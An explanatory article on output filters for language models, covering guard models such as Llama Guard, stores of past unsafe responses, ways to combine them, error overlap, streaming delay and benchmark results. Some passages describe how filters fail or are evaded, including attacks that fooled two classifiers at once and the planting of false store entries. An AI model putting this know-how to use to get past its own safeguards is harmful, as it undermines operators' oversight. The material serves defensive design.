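# Guard models and stores of past unsafe responses as filters on language model outputs

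## What an output filter is and how it is measured

An output filter is a program that checks a language model's response before the user sees it and withholds it if it looks unsafe. Developers add them because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not always work. Some users write jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it was trained to refuse, and models also produce harmful text when nobody has tried to trick them. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), who built OpenAI's moderation classifier, add in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* that businesses that build on a model sometimes want control over what it writes, because the use is sensitive or to protect their brand.

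An output filter can check text with a guard model or a store. A guard model is a separate model that labels a prompt or response safe or unsafe under a written policy. A store is an index of past examples, usually unsafe and sometimes also safe, and the filter blocks a new text that is similar enough to an unsafe example. A developer can add an example to a store immediately, but has to retrain a guard model to change what it has learned.

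### The path of one request

When a user types a question into a chatbot, a prompt check may look at the question first and refuse it. If the question passes, the language model writes a response. The output filter then examines the response, often together with the question, and the system either releases the text or shows a refusal in its place. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of these systems, describes how the open-source package Guardrails AI can instead send the model a corrective prompt and then check the new answer.

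Checking the prompt alone is not enough, because a harmless question can get a harmful answer. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and a model that suggests stealing one from the zoo. For the training data, Meta's staff labelled 13,997 pairs of prompt and response. They marked 6,769 of the prompts and 7,447 of the responses unsafe, so at least 678 pairs joined a safe prompt to an unsafe response. Meta generated the responses for this dataset, so the share in ordinary use could be quite different. It is also common for a prompt to be unsafe and the response safe, as when a model politely refuses to answer a dangerous question.

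A filter that checks only the response can miss harmful answers that look innocent without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tried a single classifier that reads the prompt, then judges the response alongside it in batches while the model is still writing. An earlier Anthropic system checked prompts and responses separately. Hired testers found 2 serious failures in 226,000 attempts with the new classifier, against 13 in 695,000 with the earlier system. The new rate is about half the old one, though two failures are few to base a rate on. The new classifier also cost about 50% more to run.

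### What the check costs in delay

A filter can run several checks without their delays adding up. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's filtering system, which runs all its detectors in parallel, so the total delay is that of the slowest one.

Filtering is harder when the response is streamed. Most chatbots display text as the model writes it, but a guard model built to judge complete responses has to wait until the response is finished. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) describes the two options this leaves. The system can hold the text back until the check is done, which makes the user wait, or it can show the text early and risk the user reading something unsafe before the check is done.

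*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to compare the delays from three ways of scheduling a guard model's checks. The simulation replayed responses averaging 160 tokens (word fragments), split into 16 chunks, with each check taking 36 milliseconds. A single check at the end adds only 36 milliseconds, but if the system withholds the response until then, a user whose model writes 40 tokens a second sees nothing for four seconds. Pausing the model to check each chunk adds 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds. Yu and colleagues prefer to check each chunk while the model writes the next, and to display only chunks that have passed. At 160 tokens a second, a ten-token chunk takes 62.5 milliseconds to write, longer than the check, so the user notices only the final 36-millisecond delay. At 320 tokens a second, the checks start to fall behind and the added delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds.

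Guards that judge every token have to be even faster. The ones Kavumba and colleagues timed took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision. The slowest time was slightly less than an 8-billion-parameter Llama model needed to write one token.

Commercial services leave part of this choice to the customer. Amazon Bedrock, a service through which companies run language models, holds chunks back by default until the check finishes, which adds some delay but improves accuracy, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. Customers can choose an asynchronous mode instead. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default interval of 50 characters between checks. A longer interval means fewer checks and larger chunks.

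The other drawback of a filter is the computing power it uses. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers added 23% to the computation needed to serve the model. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* estimates that the 2026 system adds about 1%. The 2026 system uses less because a check that needs very little computation screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs much more.

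### Guard models and stores

Moderation classifiers came before guard models and stores of known attacks. Tools such as Google's Perspective API scored website comments for toxicity, and OpenAI's 2022 classifier did similar work on text going into and out of language models. Inan and colleagues argued in 2023 that such tools made poor guards for chatbots because none treated checking a user's question and checking a model's answer as separate tasks, each enforced one fixed policy, and customers could not retrain them. Meta's alternative, Llama Guard, was a language model with the policy written into its prompt. Toolkits such as Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails brought embedding search into guardrail software, and by about 2024 vendors were offering stores of known attacks that customers could update.

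A guard model produces a probability. Llama Guard, for instance, begins its output with "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability that the first word is "unsafe" is the score. The operator chooses a cut-off, and the filter blocks any response that scores above it.

A store works by distance. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists when one draws them as arrows from the same point:

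cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (|a| × |b|), where |a| = √(a₁² + a₂²)

If a stored unsafe text has the embedding (3, 4) and a new text has (4, 3), both vectors have length 5, so their cosine similarity is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. Another text at (5, 0) has a similarity of 15 / 25 = 0.6 to the stored text. A filter with a similarity threshold of 0.8 blocks any text at least that similar to a stored example, so it blocks the text at (4, 3) and passes the one at (5, 0). Some developers use cosine distance instead, which is one minus the similarity, so a similarity of 0.8 becomes a distance of 0.2.

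Finding the closest stored example is called nearest-neighbour search. With a small store, the program can compare the new text with every entry. Larger stores use approximate methods that skip most of the comparisons and occasionally miss the true nearest match. Dong and colleagues explain how NeMo Guardrails applies the same search to prompts. It embeds the user's message, finds the most similar of its stored user intents and uses them to steer the conversation. Its entries are typical requests rather than past failures.

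The formula does not measure harm. A careful safety leaflet and dangerous instructions on the same subject may well have similar embeddings, which is one reason some developers store safe examples too. There are several competing views on how a filter should weigh a guard model's score against a close match in the store.

### Static and dynamic guards

A static guard keeps the weights and examples it had on release. A dynamic guard's store, prompt or weights change after release in response to failures its operators observe.

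Around 2024, the term "dynamic guard" had a narrower meaning. Gilhuly, in a post for the software company Arize, describes two techniques, both applied to prompts rather than responses. In one, the operator adds recent jailbreak attempts to the guard model's own prompt as examples. In the other, the filter compares each incoming prompt with a store of known attacks. Arize's version splits the prompt into chunks, embeds each chunk and blocks the request if any chunk is within a cosine distance of 0.2 of a stored attack. It comes with ten examples from a public collection, and customers can supply their own. The examples in both techniques go out of date, so someone has to keep collecting new ones.

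The older way to update a filter is to change its weights. Markov and colleagues repeatedly sampled OpenAI's production traffic and scored it with their latest classifier. They sent a mix of random, suspicious and uncertain cases to human labellers, then retrained the classifier on the results. This sampling found up to 22 times more undesired text for rare categories. A classifier retrained repeatedly in this way is dynamic in the sense used here, while a store that nobody updates is static.

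### Detection, false alarms and precision

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 responses through a filter, having already established which of them are unsafe.

| | Filter flags | Filter passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe responses | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Suppose a filter flags 80 of 100 unsafe texts and 45 of 900 safe ones. Its detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of unsafe texts it flags, or 80%. Its false positive rate is the share of safe texts it flags, or 5%. Its precision is the share of flagged texts that are unsafe, which is 80 of 125, or 64%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) = 0.71, and is low if either is low.

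These numbers all depend on the cut-off. With a stricter cut-off, the same filter might flag 60 unsafe and 9 safe responses, for a detection rate of 60% and a precision of 87%. With a looser one, it might flag 95 unsafe and 180 safe responses, and precision would fall to 35%. AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against detection rate, summarizes performance across all cut-offs. A perfect filter scores 1, and one that flags at random scores about the share of unsafe texts in the test, here 0.1. Computing AUPRC requires a graded score, so Inan and colleagues could not compute it for GPT-4 or Microsoft's moderation service, neither of which gave them a probability.

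Streaming requires additional metrics, because a filter that checks a response sixteen times has sixteen chances to raise a false alarm. Yu and colleagues therefore count a safe response as a false positive if the guard flags it at any point. On their test set, Llama Guard 3 reached an F1 of 0.918 when it judged complete responses, but it flagged 59% of the safe ones at some point when it checked them sentence by sentence. Their guard, which they trained on partial responses, flagged an average of 7.4% of safe responses across five test sets.

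Kavumba and colleagues also measure timing, recording whether a filter stops each unsafe response on time, late or never. "On time" means by the end of the first unsafe sentence, so if the system displays text immediately, the user may already have read most of that sentence. Their largest model stopped 92.6% of 813 unsafe responses on time and 2.5% late, and missed 4.9%.

Test results can overstate precision more easily than the other four basic measures. Gilhuly reports that Arize's store, in the vendor's own test, caught 86.43% of 656 jailbreak prompts and wrongly flagged 13.95% of 2,000 ordinary prompts. That is about 567 correct flags and 279 wrong ones, a precision of 67%. But about a quarter of the test prompts were jailbreaks, and real traffic contains far less unsafe text. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled and hateful threats in 0.017%.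 If jailbreaks were as rare as self-harm was in that sample, the same detection and false positive rates would produce about 400 flags for every correct one.

This is why filters in real products have to run at false positive rates far below those in most published tests. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system silently on Anthropic's production traffic, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges between users and the model. The 2025 version had refused 0.38%. At a 5% false positive rate, the filter in the table would block one safe response in twenty.

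### Unsafe according to whom

All of these measures require texts that someone has already labeled safe or unsafe according to a policy. The core of the policy is a hazard taxonomy, a list of the harm categories that a guard model should apply, with rules on where each category begins. No standard list exists. Dong and colleagues note that regulations differ between countries and that a company may need looser privacy rules for internal use than the public would. Markov and colleagues label "I will kill you" as violence but concede that the same words may be fine in a novel. Under Meta's policy for Llama Guard, if a user hints at self-harm, any reply without links to health resources counts as unsafe, however supportive it is.

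A benchmark score therefore depends on how closely the guard's policy matches the benchmark's, as well as on the guard's skill. Inan and colleagues tested Llama Guard on 1,680 prompts that OpenAI had labelled under its own rules. The AUPRC was 0.837 with Meta's policy, 0.847 with OpenAI's category names in the guard's prompt, and 0.872 with descriptions and a few examples added, all without further training. Kavumba and colleagues compared the strict and loose settings of Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard from Alibaba, and the better setting depended on the benchmark. On ToxicChat, a collection of user prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 0.80 in the loose setting and 0.75 in the strict one. On Aegis, another collection, it had an F1 of 0.76 in the loose setting and 0.86 in the strict one.

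## How a guard model and a store of past failures are combined

An operator runs a guard model and a store together because the two tend to make different mistakes. The operator has to decide what the filter does when they disagree.

### Five designs

In the algorithms below, g is the guard model's probability that a response is unsafe, and s is the cosine similarity between the response and the nearest unsafe example in the store. The operator picks a threshold G for g and a threshold S for s. All five designs work the same way on prompts.

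The simplest design blocks a response if either layer flags it.

```
compute g and s
if g ≥ G or s ≥ S: block
otherwise: release
```

If either layer can block a response on its own, each can catch what the other misses, but users get the false alarms of both. This design also responds fastest to a new failure, because the filter blocks close copies of an example as soon as the operator stores it, whatever the guard's score. Running the layers in parallel keeps the delay short.

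The opposite design blocks only if both layers flag the response.

```
compute g and s
if g ≥ G and s ≥ S: block
otherwise: release
```

Requiring both the guard model and the store to flag a response before blocking it sharply reduces false alarms. The rule suits a store of past failures poorly, because a response unlike anything in the store always gets through, however high its guard score. It works better when one layer flags very broadly and the other determines which of the flagged responses to block.

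Cunningham and colleagues first tested Anthropic's two-stage screening in this form, though neither stage was a store of past failures. The large classifier checks only what the small one flags, so they set the small one to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal test data. The small classifier cost about a third as much to run as the large one and sent it about 10% of traffic. Together, the two therefore cost about 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 times as much as running the large classifier on everything.

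A third design runs the cheap store first and the guard on whatever is left.

```
compute s
if s ≥ S: block
otherwise: compute g
    if g ≥ G: block
    otherwise: release
```

Checking the store first, and running the guard only on responses the store passes, blocks exactly the same responses as the either-flags rule. It avoids running the guard on responses the store has already blocked, but in ordinary traffic this saves little. If the store flags 2% of responses, the guard still has to check the other 98%, and each of those now waits for two checks in a row. The extra wait is short. Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RigorLLM*, measured 1.02 seconds per prompt with a nearest-neighbour search and 0.96 without it. To avoid more guard runs, the operator could let the store release responses close to known safe examples, but then a harmful response that resembles a safe one never reaches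 the guard.

The fourth design turns the store's result into a probability and averages it with the guard's. The store has to hold safe examples as well as unsafe ones.

```
p = share of the k nearest stored examples that are unsafe
score = w × p + (1 − w) × g
if score ≥ T: block
otherwise: release
```

Suppose four of the five nearest examples are unsafe, so p is 0.8, and the guard's probability is 0.3. With equal weights the score is 0.55, so a filter with a cut-off of 0.5 blocks the response, although the guard alone would have passed it. Yuan and colleagues use this weighted average and choose the weight by trying a range of values. Anthropic's production system averages two raw scores, with a weight of 0.55 on a probe (a very small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations) and 0.45 on a separate language model. The system is also a cascade, because it computes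 this average only for the 5.5% of traffic that the probe escalates.

Averaging makes the filter slow to respond to new kinds of failure. If the store holds a single example of a new kind of attack and the next four nearest examples are safe, p is only 0.2 and the score barely changes. Giving closer examples more weight would help.

In the last design, the store makes no decision of its own. The filter puts the nearest stored examples into the guard's prompt.

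```
find the stored examples nearest to the response
add them, with their labels, to the guard's prompt
compute g from the longer prompt
if g ≥ G: block
otherwise: release
```

*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) checks prompts by giving the guard model the two nearest safe and two nearest unsafe examples. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) describes a variant that adds only past items above a similarity threshold, each with its category and the confidence of the earlier verdict. *Membrane* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which also filters prompts, uses a language model to discard retrieved entries that don't apply to the case, so every prompt needs two model calls.

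This design helps because the guard receives both texts and can respond to a difference between them that their embeddings do not capture. The guard can still be wrong, even with good examples. Yuan and colleagues describe an attack prompt for which NeMo Guardrails retrieved examples of the right harmful category, but the language model classed the prompt as an ordinary request.

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) compared copying the nearest example's verdict with showing the examples to a language model. The verdicts were on actions by AI agents, such as shell commands and database queries, rather than on prompts or responses. When harmful and harmless actions looked alike, copying the verdict was right only about 58% of the time, and no similarity threshold made it precise. Showing past cases to a language model raised accuracy from about 70% to 84% when two models had to agree on each case before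 it entered the store, but by only about 2 points without that requirement. Yang, an independent researcher, used curated collections of actions, so these figures may not carry over to live traffic.

In every design, the operator also has to decide what happens when a layer returns nothing. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, asked three reasoning models to score prompts within a limit of 16 tokens. None returned a valid score in 100 attempts, because they used up the limit before answering. If the software reads a guard model's empty reply as "safe", a filter that acts when either layer flags a response will rely on the store alone, and nobody will be warned.

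### How the errors add up

Suppose the guard misses 30% of unsafe responses, the store misses 40%, and a response is blocked if either one flags it. An unsafe response then gets through only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, this happens to 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of unsafe responses. If the store also misses everything the guard misses, 30% get through and the store adds nothing. If they never miss the same response, none get through. Their separate detection rates are therefore not enough to predict how well they work together.

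The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If the guard wrongly flags 1% of safe responses and the store wrongly flags 2%, blocking every response that either one flags will block between 2% and 3% of safe responses. If their errors are independent, the share is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 = 2.98%.

| | Errors overlap as much as possible | Errors are independent | Errors never overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses missed, either flags | 30% | 12% | 0% |
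| Unsafe responses missed, both must flag | 40% | 58% | 70% |
| Safe responses blocked, either flags | 2% | 2.98% | 3% |
| Safe responses blocked, both must flag | 1% | 0.02% | 0% |

Under the either-flags rule, overlap between the layers' errors strongly affects misses but barely affects false positives. An operator who wants to keep the combined false positive rate below 1% can limit each layer to 0.5%, which works however the errors overlap. Leong describes this correction for monitors that run in parallel, along with a looser one for independent errors. With two layers, the looser correction allows each a rate of 0.501%, so assuming independence gains almost nothing.

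Under this rule, an operator willing to accept a false positive rate of 3% instead of 1% could also catch more unsafe responses without the store, by lowering the guard's cut-off. The store is worth having if adding it catches more than the guard alone would at the same total false positive rate.

Overlap can be measured by running both layers on the same unsafe texts and counting how many of one layer's misses the other catches. Leong did this with pairs of classifiers on prompts. An automated attack that targeted only one classifier had produced 49 harmful prompts which that classifier scored as safe. Llama Guard flagged 37 of them, and another moderation model flagged 46. But in a separate test, an attack with full access to two related classifiers got both to score the prompt as safe in 11 of 20 cases. So the overlap measured on past attacks may be much lower than the overlap under attack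 by someone who knows about both layers.

### Why the errors coincide

The most obvious reason a guard and a store miss the same responses is that they share training data. If a dataset omits a certain type of fraud, a guard trained on it will probably pass responses that help with that fraud, and a store filled from it will contain nothing similar enough to match them. Adding the store would raise the measured detection rate only if the test included other kinds of harm. In an extreme case, the operator fills the store with responses the guard has flagged, so the guard already catches almost everything in it.

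A shared encoder, or embedding model, has a similar effect. Some designs take the store's embeddings from the guard model. Yuan and colleagues, for example, use Llama Guard's internal representation of a text as its embedding. If that representation is nearly the same for a harmful text and a harmless one, both the guard and the store will have trouble telling them apart. The two can still give different results, because the store compares the representation with labelled examples, while the guard passes it through its trained output layer.

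Even models from different companies have similar weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' wrong answers on multiple-choice exams. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different developers.

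Kim and colleagues used exam questions, where two models can both be wrong but choose different answers. When the only choices are safe and unsafe, two models that are both wrong always agree, so the relevant measure is how often they are wrong about the same text. The results are still a reason to doubt that two large guard models make independent errors.

Combining filters that work from different inputs may do better than combining filters that work from the same ones. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break Anthropic's safeguards. Scores from a probe, which reads the protected model's activations, and a separate classifier were less correlated than scores from two separate classifiers, and the probe combined with a classifier let through the fewest attacks. All of them had learned from the same kind of data, so the difference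 probably came from the probe's access to the activations. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for the combination on the same exchanges they used to test it, which slightly inflates its result, but equal weights did nearly as well. The experiment did not include a store of past failures, which also works differently from a guard model.

### What one stored example covers

With a similarity threshold of 0.8, the filter blocks any text whose embedding points within about 37 degrees of a stored example's. That region covers about a fifth of all directions if embeddings have two numbers, a tenth if they have three, and a tiny fraction if they have hundreds, as real embeddings do. It can still contain a lot of ordinary writing, because the embeddings of real texts bunch together in a small part of the space.

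Its effect depends on which texts fall inside it. Suppose a stored unsafe response has the embedding (3, 4), a safety leaflet on the same subject has (1, 5), and a reworded version of the harmful response has (5, 1). The last two embeddings both have a length of √26, or about 5.1.

similarity of the leaflet = (3 × 1 + 4 × 5) / (5 × 5.1) = 0.90

similarity of the reworded response = (3 × 5 + 4 × 1) / (5 × 5.1) = 0.75

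No threshold blocks the harmful response without also blocking the leaflet. At a threshold of 0.8, the filter blocks only the leaflet. At 0.7 it blocks both, and at 0.95 it releases both.

*Similarity Is Not Validity* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about semantic caches, which save money by reusing an old answer when a new question resembles an earlier one. If a wrong match is at least as similar to the new question as a right one, every threshold that accepts the right match also accepts the wrong one. Such pairs are common because adding one condition to a question can change its correct answer while barely changing its embedding. In a safety filter, the equivalent might be a few words that turn advice on preventing an accident into advice on causing one.

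They also argue that a better way of comparing embeddings can't solve this. An embedding compresses a text and can lose the detail that separates a right match from a wrong one, and no method that uses only the embeddings can recover it. The original text still contains that detail, which is a good reason to pair a store with a guard model that reads the text.

One way operators can improve the fit is to store more examples of the same failure. If the store also holds (5, 1), it covers the reworded response and texts close to it. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) sorted the errors of its guard model for responses into types and generated many new responses of each type as training data. An operator could also put such variants in a store.

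Another option is to store safe examples and block a response only if its nearest neighbour is unsafe. If the leaflet is stored as safe, the filter releases it, along with any other response that is closer to the leaflet than to the unsafe example. A harmful response at (1, 3) has a similarity of 0.95 to the unsafe example and 0.99 to the leaflet, so the filter releases it too. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports a comparable problem in training. Relabelling 19,033 borderline responses as safe, with no matching unsafe ones, halved the false positive rate but lowered detection by 17 points. The developers concluded that the model had begun to treat whole topics as safe. They then paired every safe response with an unsafe one that answered the same prompt in similar words and at similar length.

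Each entry in Membrane, by Choi and colleagues, states the conditions for blocking a prompt and the conditions for allowing a harmless prompt that looks like it. The text they embed describes the attack's method more than its subject, so one entry can match prompts on quite different subjects that use the same method.

A third option is to train a small classifier on the embeddings. It draws one boundary using all the safe and unsafe examples, rather than a separate region around each. *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (2024) reports that this approach detected jailbreak prompts better than distance alone. The operator has to refit the classifier to include a new example. The classifier can't recover details lost in the embedding either.

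Coverage also depends on whether the store holds prompts, which cover similar ways of asking, or responses, which cover similar harmful answers. Many different jailbreaks can lead to the same answer, so one stored response might cover many prompts. But a polite refusal that repeats the user's request may also be close to a stored harmful answer.

### The update loop

Keeping a store up to date takes six steps:

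1. Find an unsafe response that the filter released.
2. Confirm that it breaks the policy.
3. Embed it.
4. Compare it with a large set of safe responses.
5. Set its similarity threshold and add it to the store.
6. Retire it when it no longer helps.

The first step, finding a failure, is the hardest because the filter can't detect its own misses: it has already scored those responses as safe. Leong points out that a classifier whose accuracy falls from 95% to 80% gives no error signal until someone supplies correct labels, and in live systems those usually arrive late. The failure has to be found another way, such as through a second judge (another model that reviews released responses), a user report or human review.

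Users will report a response that upsets them, but someone who used a jailbreak to get dangerous instructions has no reason to complain. Having people review random responses is slow. If one in 10,000 released responses is unsafe, a reviewer has to read about 10,000 to find one. Reviewing only responses that scored just below the cut-off is quicker, but it misses unsafe responses that scored far below it.

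A second judge can read every released response, but it also raises false alarms. Suppose it detects 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. If one of 10,000 released responses is unsafe, the judge will probably find it, but will also raise about 100 false alarms. It will do worse if it tends to miss the same failures as the guard, so Choi and colleagues use a judge from a different model family. On one benchmark of prompts, replacing this judge's verdicts with the correct labels changed the final scores by at most 1.6 points. But half of the prompts in that test were harmful, which makes failures far easier to find than in real traffic.

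Failures need to be confirmed before they are stored because many apparent failures are not genuine. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports a review of 3,107 apparent errors that an earlier version made on responses, of which only 66.6% were genuine. The benchmark's label was wrong in 19.4% of cases, and 18.1% came from a difference between the benchmark's policy and HaloGuard's. Some errors had two causes. An operator who stored every apparent miss without review would fill the store with harmless examples, each of which would block similar responses. In Yang's tests on agent actions, requiring two judges to agree raised the share of correct entries in the store from 70% to 97%. Operators also need to control what enters the store because attackers may try to plant false entries.

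Embedding the confirmed failure is quick. Chen and colleagues estimate that updating the store takes minutes to hours, while retraining a guard takes days to weeks. The same model must embed both the stored examples and new responses, so an operator who changes that model has to embed the whole store again.

The operator then measures how similar the new example is to each of a large collection of known safe responses, preferably including some on the same subject. If the closest one has a similarity of 0.90, a threshold of 0.91 would let it through. A single threshold for the whole store, though convenient, will be too loose for some examples and too strict for others. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) describes this as a basic limit of semantic caches, where the best threshold varies widely between entries.

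The operator needs to test each new entry and also rerun the whole store on safe text from time to time, because small false positive rates can add up. If a new entry flags none of 10,000 safe responses, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 0.03%, by the usual 95% confidence calculation. A thousand such entries could together block up to 30% of safe responses, though in practice they would flag many of the same responses and the total would be much lower. Even with paired entries, Membrane refused a larger share of harmless prompts on 11 of 12 test streams as it updated its store. In the worst case, the share rose from 5.1% to 17.0%.

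Old entries also need review because some become duplicates, some no longer match the policy, and others mostly catch safe text. Each time Membrane reviews a case, a language model chooses whether to create, update or delete an entry, or do nothing. A simple program then rejects duplicates and entries that would exceed the store's capacity. Lack of use is a weak reason to delete an entry. Attackers may have stopped using a method because the filter blocks it, and they could return to it once the entry is gone.

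### An early vendor test

Arize's embedding guard uses a store without a guard model. Arize published its test of the guard in about 2024, so the example is dated, and the test covered only prompts. The company says the guard can also check a model's responses, and it recommends storing about ten examples to balance performance against delay.

In the test that Gilhuly reports, the guard caught about 86% of jailbreak prompts and wrongly flagged about 14% of ordinary ones. Catching that many jailbreaks with so few examples is impressive if the test was hard, but Gilhuly does not say whether the stored examples and the test prompts came from the same public collection. If they did, many test prompts may have been close copies of the stored examples. The median delay of 1.41 seconds covers the whole call to GPT-3.5, so it does not show how much the guard added.

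The false positive rate is the bigger problem. Part of it may come from checking each prompt in chunks, because one false match blocks the whole prompt. If each chunk had a 1% chance of a false match, and the chances were independent, a prompt of 15 chunks would have a 14% chance of being blocked by mistake.

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is harmful in real traffic. Out of 100,000 prompts, 100 are harmful and the guard flags 86 of them. It also flags 13.95% of the 99,900 ordinary prompts, or about 13,936. So 86 of its roughly 14,022 flags are correct, a precision of about 0.6%. For half of the flags to be correct at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

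Adding a guard model under the either-flags rule would not remove any of the store's wrong flags, because it can only add flags. Requiring both to flag a prompt would reduce them. Suppose the guard model detects 70% of harmful prompts, wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones and makes errors independent of the store's. Together they would flag 61 of the 100 harmful prompts and about 139 ordinary ones, a precision of 30%. The filter would miss 39 harmful prompts instead of 14.

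The way a filter responds to a flag can reduce the harm from false flags. Arize's *LLM Guardrails 101* (2024) lists three options: giving a standard reply, asking the model for a new response, or raising an error in the software. It suggests a new response for text that might embarrass a company and a standard reply for jailbreaks. At a precision of 0.6%, nearly everyone who received the standard reply would have asked an ordinary question.

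## Benchmark tests of fixed guard models such as Llama Guard

A store of past unsafe responses is worth adding only if the guard model misses unsafe responses on its own. Developers measure how much it misses with benchmarks, which are collections of prompts or responses already labeled safe or unsafe. Most comparisons include Meta's Llama Guard, a fixed guard model that developers can download and run themselves.

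### How Llama Guard works

Inan and colleagues built the first Llama Guard from the smallest of the three Llama 2 models, which has 7 billion parameters, to keep running costs low. They fine-tuned it on three quarters of their 13,997 labelled pairs and kept the rest for testing. Training took 500 steps, roughly one pass through the training data.

To check a text, the software fills in an instruction with four parts. The first is the task, which specifies whether the guard classifies the user's messages or the model's. The second is the hazard taxonomy, a numbered list of categories with a description of what each allows and forbids. The original list had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and other criminal planning. The third part is the conversation, and the fourth sets the format of the answer. One model can check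 both prompts and responses because only a few words of the instruction differ between the two tasks.

The first token of the guard's answer gives both the verdict and the score. If the verdict is "unsafe", the guard outputs the codes of the violated categories on a second line. To get a separate score for one category, an operator can run the guard again with only that category listed in the instruction.

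Operators adapt the guard to their own policy by rewriting the list of categories in its instruction. This works only if the guard applies the list it is given rather than the one most common in its training data. Inan and colleagues therefore deleted random categories from the instruction in some training examples. In others, they deleted the categories that the text violated and changed its label to "safe". After this training, a pharmacy chatbot's operator should be able to remove the category for controlled substances without retraining the guard.

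Llama Guard can also be adapted by further fine-tuning, though this takes more resources. When trained on 20% of the training data from ToxicChat, a collection of user prompts, it did about as well as a plain Llama 2 model trained on all of it.

### The first results

On Meta's own test set, Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.953 on responses and 0.945 on prompts. OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.769 and 0.764, and Google's Perspective API scored 0.699 and 0.728. The comparison favours Llama Guard because the labels follow Meta's policy and come from the same labelling project as the training data. On responses about guns and illegal weapons, Llama Guard scored 0.716 and OpenAI's service 0.060, but OpenAI's service had no weapons category. Some categories were also very small. The full dataset has 96 responses that broke the self-harm rules, so the test set, a random quarter of the data, would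 contain about 24.

Llama Guard's lead over OpenAI's service was smaller on datasets from outside Meta. It scored 0.626 on ToxicChat, compared with 0.588 for OpenAI's service, and the two scored almost the same on OpenAI's own test set. Both outside tests used only prompts, so in 2023 all the published evidence on how well Llama Guard judged responses came from Meta's own labels.

### Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4

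Llama Guard 2 was an update built on Llama 3. Meta changed more in Llama Guard 3, released in 2024 and built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Llama Guard 3 used 13 hazard categories from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, added a fourteenth for abuse of code interpreters, and covered seven languages besides English. To get more unsafe responses for training, Meta wrote prompts that stopped its model from refusing, then had Llama 3 label the responses.

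In Meta's test, Llama Guard 3 detected 93.1% of unsafe English responses and wrongly flagged 4.0% of safe ones, for an F1 of 0.939. It detected 80.5% of unsafe responses in other languages. When the model it was checking used tools such as web search, it wrongly flagged 17.6% of safe responses.

Llama Guard 4, from 2025, has 12 billion parameters and can also judge images. Meta made it from Llama 4 Scout, whose layers contain one shared block that processes every token and sixteen specialised blocks that a router chooses between. Meta removed the router and the specialised blocks, then fine-tuned the remaining model on safety labels. According to Meta's model card, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the guard detected 69% of unsafe responses in English and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones, with an F1 of 0.61. In seven other languages, it detected only 43% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 3% of safe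 ones.

The card reports an English F1 score 8 points higher than Llama Guard 3's, which means Llama Guard 3 scored about 0.53 on this test. A year earlier, Meta had reported 0.94 for the same model. The newer test gives every hazard category equal weight, so rare and difficult categories count for more, and it presumably used different responses too. An operator who relied on the 0.94 figure would have expected a much better filter than one who relied on the 0.53.

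Llama Guard 4 is still the newest version in the comparisons that *HaloGuard 2.0* collects.

### Filtering prompts, responses or both

In 2024 Meta also tested Llama Guard 3 in a complete system, with the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 writing the responses. Meta counted violations (unsafe responses that got through) and false refusals of harmless requests. The table shows how each changed compared with the same model without a filter.

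| Language | Violations: prompt filter | Violations: output filter | Violations: both | False refusals: prompt filter | False refusals: output filter | False refusals: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −76% | −75% | −86% | +95% | +25% | +102% |
| French | −38% | −45% | −59% | +27% | +4% | +29% |
| German | −57% | −60% | −77% | +32% | +14% | +37% |
| Hindi | −54% | −54% | −71% | +60% | +14% | +62% |
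| Italian | −34% | −34% | −48% | +27% | +5% | +29% |
| Portuguese | −51% | −57% | −65% | +35% | +13% | +39% |
| Spanish | −41% | −50% | −60% | +26% | +10% | +27% |
| Thai | −43% | −39% | −51% | +37% | +8% | +39% |

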